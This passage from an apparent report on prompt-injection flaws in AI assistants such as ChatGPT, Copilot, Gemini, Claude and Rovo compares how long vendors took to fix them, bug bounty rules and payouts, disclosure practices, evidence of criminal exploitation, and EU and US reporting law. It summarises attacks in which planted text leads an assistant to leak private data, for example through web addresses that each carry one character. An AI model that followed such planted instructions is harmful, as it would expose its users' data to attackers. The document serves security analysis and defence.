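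| Hidden text in a link (claude.ai) | Not given | By 18 March 2026 | 18 March 2026 | Invisible text in the chat box | None named | None found |
| Calendar event that runs a program (Claude Desktop) | Not given | Declined | 9 Feb 2026 | – | None named | – |
| RovoBlast (Rovo) | 4 Nov 2025 | 8 July 2026 | July 2026 | Running a link's text | None by 8 Aug 2026 | Yes, the document attack |
| Document attack (Rovo) | 23 May 2026 | No confirmed fix | 5 Aug 2026 | – | None by 8 Aug 2026 | – |

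Six of the fixes clearly date from 2025, and researchers have since published ways around five of them. The later fixes look better, but researchers have had less time to find ways around them.

### How long the fixes took

Only three cases have an exact date for both the report and the fix. ZombieAgent took 81 days to fix, Reprompt 135 and RovoBlast 246. OpenAI fixed ShadowLeak in about seven weeks but took 77 days to confirm it. CoSnitch took 230 to 260 days to fix, depending on when in December Microsoft received the report.

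The difficulty of the repair does not explain these differences. Of these five, RovoBlast and CoSnitch took longest to fix, yet both let a link run text as the user's own request, which ordinary software can prevent. OpenAI had to choose between safety and a useful feature to fix ZombieAgent, but did so in a third of the time Atlassian took to fix RovoBlast. Doubt about the RovoBlast report does not explain the delay either, because Atlassian had accepted the report and paid for it six months before the fix. Other features may have relied on such links, or the work may have had a low priority.

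There are too few dates to rank the vendors by speed. OpenAI's times alone range from seven weeks for ShadowLeak to about ten months for the Azure route that Rehberger reported in 2024.

### Which reports become public

Published cases are a small and unusual sample of the reports vendors receive. Google (2025) received more than 150 reports in the first year of its AI bounties, and at least 25 of them, or one in six, led to what it calls key improvements. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* adds over 70 reports from an invitation-only event in Tokyo in April 2025. Public accounts exist for only a few of these reports.

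Successful attacks are far more likely to be published than failed ones. A company that tries for a month to get data out of Gemini and fails has little to publish, although its failure would be useful evidence about Google's defences. The table therefore cannot show how often attacks succeed or which assistant is safest. A product may have many entries only because more researchers tested it.

Most of the researchers work for companies that sell security products. Radware ended its account of ZombieAgent with an invitation to try its protection for AI agents. Selling these products gives researchers a reason to choose alarming demonstrations and to call an attack "zero-click" when the victim had to upload a file. This incentive matters less for facts that a vendor has confirmed, such as whether a flaw existed and when it was fixed.

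Published cases probably also make vendors look worse than they are. Researchers whose reports are rejected or ignored have more reason to publish, and often more freedom, than those whose reports led to a quick fix and a payment. Schwartzman published as soon as he found that nobody would accept his report, and PromptArmor published after Atlassian didn't answer two messages.

### What earns a bounty

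OpenAI, Microsoft and Google do not pay for reports of planted text that only changes an answer. The researcher has to show harm to someone else, usually by attacking a second test account.

OpenAI (2026) announced on 25 March that it would pay for reports of planted text that reliably hijacks a victim's agent and makes it take a harmful action or leak sensitive information. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, last revised on 7 April 2026, excludes prompt injection that has no security impact on anyone but the attacker.

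Google's AI bug bounty programme, launched in October 2025, pays for data theft, whatever the method, and treats a prompt injection without such an effect as a content problem. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that prompt injection is outside the programme's scope. But one of Google's own examples of a qualifying bug, which OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* describes, is an injection that summarises all of the victim's email and sends the summary to the attacker. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), in *How we’re securing the AI frontier*, ask people to report content problems through the feedback button in each product, because it records the model version and context that Google's engineers need.

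Google previously handled these reports as a form of abuse. In March 2025, its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* distinguished security flaws, which need a fix, from abuse risks, which often come with useful features and need safeguards. Gemini's ability to write to a calendar fits the second description well. The rules covered hidden injections that changed the victim's account, with a maximum reward of $13,337.

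OpenAI's published rules are the only ones that set a minimum success rate, requiring an attack to work at least 50 per cent of the time. This keeps OpenAI's staff from spending days on an attack that worked once, but it excludes some dangerous ones. An email that works one time in five would miss the threshold, yet if the assistants of 50 employees read it, about ten would leak data. The rule is also hard to apply to attacks near the threshold. If an attack succeeds exactly half the time, a tester who runs it ten times has a 38 per cent chance of seeing fewer than five successes. ShadowLeak would have been such a case, since it worked in half of OpenAI's own tests.

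Microsoft requires that a flaw be reproducible on the latest version but doesn't specify what percentage of attempts must succeed. It also asks for the ID of the conversation in which the attack worked, which presumably helps its engineers find out what happened on the servers even if the attack fails the next time.

The table gives the highest standard payment for stealing data.

| Programme | Date of rules | Highest standard payment for data theft |
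|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Safety Bug Bounty | March 2026 | $7,500 |
| Microsoft, Copilot for personal accounts | April 2026 | $12,000 as information disclosure, $20,000 as command injection |
| Microsoft, Microsoft 365 Copilot event | February to March 2026 | $8,000 as information disclosure, $20,000 as command injection |
| Google, AI Vulnerability Reward Program | October 2025 | $15,000 |
| Anthropic, Bug Bounty | May 2026 | Not given in the announcement |
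| Atlassian, Bugcrowd programme | June 2026 | $12,000 for any flaw |

The size of an award can depend more on how the vendor classifies the flaw than on the data exposed. Microsoft's CVE records classify EchoLeak, SearchLeak and CoSnitch as command injection, which has a much higher top award than information disclosure. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* is the source of OpenAI's figure and says that the report must also recommend mitigations. OpenAI's separate programme for conventional security flaws pays up to $100,000, according to DIGIT, and OpenAI may move a report from one programme to the other. A researcher who reports a data theft therefore cannot know in advance which award scale applies.

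Google pays up to $20,000 for reports of attacks that change a victim's account or data, more than it pays for reports of attacks that steal data. Miggo's attack did both, since it created an event and filled it with private notes. Under Google's rules, a panel pays the higher reward when both apply.

### How the rules changed

In 2025 and 2026, several vendors began paying for reports of these attacks or opened their bounty programmes to more people. In July 2024, OpenAI did not accept reports of model issues through Bugcrowd or pay for them. It later ran an invitation-only safety bounty, and heise online's *OpenAI supplements bug bounty program with data security* reports that the March 2026 announcement opened it to everyone. The bounty explicitly covers connectors.

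In February 2025, Microsoft extended its bounty for the consumer Copilot to flaws of moderate severity. It has been less generous with the business product, Microsoft 365 Copilot, which holds company data. Its dedicated programme for that product ran from 17 February to 18 March 2026, and only participants in a live hacking event could earn awards. Other researchers could still report flaws and might receive an award under another programme. Microsoft sometimes pays more than its published maximum of $30,000, as it did when it awarded Rubrik $48,000 for ChatMate.

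Anthropic ran an unpaid disclosure programme until 7 May 2026, when it closed the programme to new reports and directed researchers to a paid bounty (Anthropic, 2026). The old terms required a working demonstration and excluded "adversarial testing of our models" and content issues with prompts and responses. If the same exclusions applied in October 2025, they may explain why Rehberger's report was closed within an hour as a model safety issue. Anthropic's separate bounty on model safety does not cover reports like his, because it is for universal jailbreaks, which make a model break its rules whatever the request.

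In April 2025, a customer wrote on an Atlassian community page that he could not find the company's AI features in its bounty programme and asked about Rovo. By January 2026, Atlassian had awarded $6,000 for RovoBlast, a flaw in Rovo. A third-party directory's *Atlassian* entry from June 2026 lists Rovo and Atlassian's MCP server as eligible but excludes apps from Atlassian's marketplace. A connector made by another company may therefore fall under different rules from the assistant that uses it.

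The exclusions also affect what gets fixed. Microsoft rules out flaws that depend on the user's configuration or unlikely user actions, which resembles Anthropic's reason for declining the Desktop Extensions report. According to Help Net Security, in 2026 Microsoft, like Anthropic, declined a report from Forever Security because the user had agreed to trust a project folder. A vendor can still fix a flaw it won't pay for, but the researcher has less reason to report another.

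### What customers can learn from a server-side fix

In October 2026, GitHub fixed a fake address bar in its Copilot app with version 1.1.29. Administrators can check the version on each computer to find the ones that still need the update. By contrast, as The Hacker News points out, customers had no patch to apply after either Rovo report, so they have no version number to check.

A CVE helps security teams a little by giving them a fixed name for the flaw, a severity score and an official record of it. But because Microsoft and OpenAI follow different CVE policies, a company that tracks its suppliers by CVE would have entries for EchoLeak, SearchLeak and CoSnitch but none for ShadowLeak or ZombieAgent, and might wrongly conclude that ChatGPT had the better security record.

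Customers may learn very little even when a vulnerability has a CVE. The building firm could not tell from Microsoft's advisory for SearchLeak whether another attack could still use Bing to relay data.

The best evidence that a fix works usually comes from the person who reported the flaw. After Atlassian's repair, loacker retested RovoBlast, and Check Point retried its pop-up. These researchers know the attack well and would gain from finding that it still worked, so if it fails when they retry it, that is fairly good evidence of a fix. But a retest covers only the attack they tried, on the day they tried it. The vendor can later replace the model or rewrite the surrounding software without telling anyone, and the old flaw may return.

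Retesting also depends on the vendor telling the researcher about the fix. OpenAI took a month to do so after it repaired ShadowLeak. Anthropic could resolve the question about the Claude upload route by stating whether claude.ai now rejects another account's key.

### Reasons to withhold detail, and OpenAI's published design

Vendors have some good reasons to publish little. Many assistants share the same weaknesses, so a full account of one fix can show attackers what to try on a competitor's product. A vendor may also suspect that its first fix is incomplete and want time to look for variants of the attack. Secrecy about classifiers has lasting value, because an attacker who knows exactly what a classifier detects can practise evading it.

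These reasons are much weaker for a rule that ordinary software enforces. Rehberger found ways around url_safe even though OpenAI kept its workings secret. In 2026 OpenAI published the rule behind Safe Url. An attacker who reads it learns that the pages he needs must be in OpenAI's index, but he still has to get them there.

Publishing the paper also brought OpenAI suggestions from Rehberger, who read it and proposed on Embrace The Red two ways to make the remaining leak harder to exploit. He didn't need to break into anything to come up with them, because he knew from the paper what the check was supposed to do. Publication also helps customers, because a company with short secrets can see that Safe Url does not fully protect them and consider Lockdown Mode.

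Other vendors could describe a fix in the same way without publishing an attack. A useful advisory would name the component that changed, the products covered and the dates when customers were exposed. It could also include a harmless test, such as asking the assistant to open an invented address on a server the customer controls. OpenAI has not done all of this. It explained Safe Url's design, but customers still have to rely on its statements about which products apply it.

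### Evidence of use by criminals

No published account identifies a victim of any attack in the table. Microsoft said that EchoLeak affected no customers and that it knew of no exploitation of SearchLeak. Radware had not seen ShadowLeak used, and Cato knew of no real attacks using the ReLeak methods.

This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the victim of an attack such as ShadowLeak would have noticed nothing and had no reason to complain. A RovoBlast attack would also have been hard to spot, since its audit trail resembled ordinary research, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant*.

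The vendors' logs would be better evidence of whether anyone exploited the flaws. OpenAI could search for conversations that opened a series of web addresses, each carrying a single character, and Microsoft could look for requests that Teams or Bing relayed to unfamiliar servers. In their public statements, the vendors do not say whether anyone ran such a search or how far back the logs went. A vendor that says it knows of no exploitation may have searched six months of records and found nothing, or it may simply have received no complaints.

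Criminals may also have had little need for these methods while ordinary phishing and stolen passwords still worked. That would fit Google's 2025 statement that attackers rarely used prompt injection, but it would not mean that such attacks will stay rare.

### What the law requires

Most of the relevant laws apply only when someone has stolen data, not when a flaw is merely found. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation normally has 72 hours to report a breach of personal data to its regulator, and it must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. When a company uses an assistant on its own files, the vendor usually processes the data on the company's behalf, so the vendor must tell the company about a breach and the company must report it. A researcher who extracts invented data from his own test account causes no breach. In the United States,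 the Securities and Exchange Commission requires listed companies to disclose material cybersecurity incidents, but not flaws that nobody has exploited.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act comes closer to requiring disclosure. Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available. These reports go to a national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, rather than to the public, but the manufacturer must also inform affected users.

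A flaw is "actively exploited" when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission, so a researcher's demonstration does not count. Microsoft fixed the ReLeak routes after the reporting duty had begun, but based on the published facts, it had nothing to report under this rule.

The Act covers only some cloud assistants. It applies to products with digital elements, including software that people install. A remote service counts as part of such a product if the manufacturer is responsible for the service's software and the product could not perform one of its functions without it. An assistant available only through a website is probably outside the Act, although a separate EU directive, NIS2, requires many cloud providers to report significant incidents. The Act probably covers the ChatGPT app for macOS and the servers that generate its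 answers. OpenAI might then have to report an exploited flaw on those servers even if most of the victims had used the website.

From 11 December 2027, the Act will also require manufacturers to publish information about the vulnerabilities they have fixed, including a description and the severity, once a security update is available. They may delay publication in justified cases. The rule's effect on these assistants will depend largely on whether regulators treat an unannounced change on the vendor's own servers as a security update.
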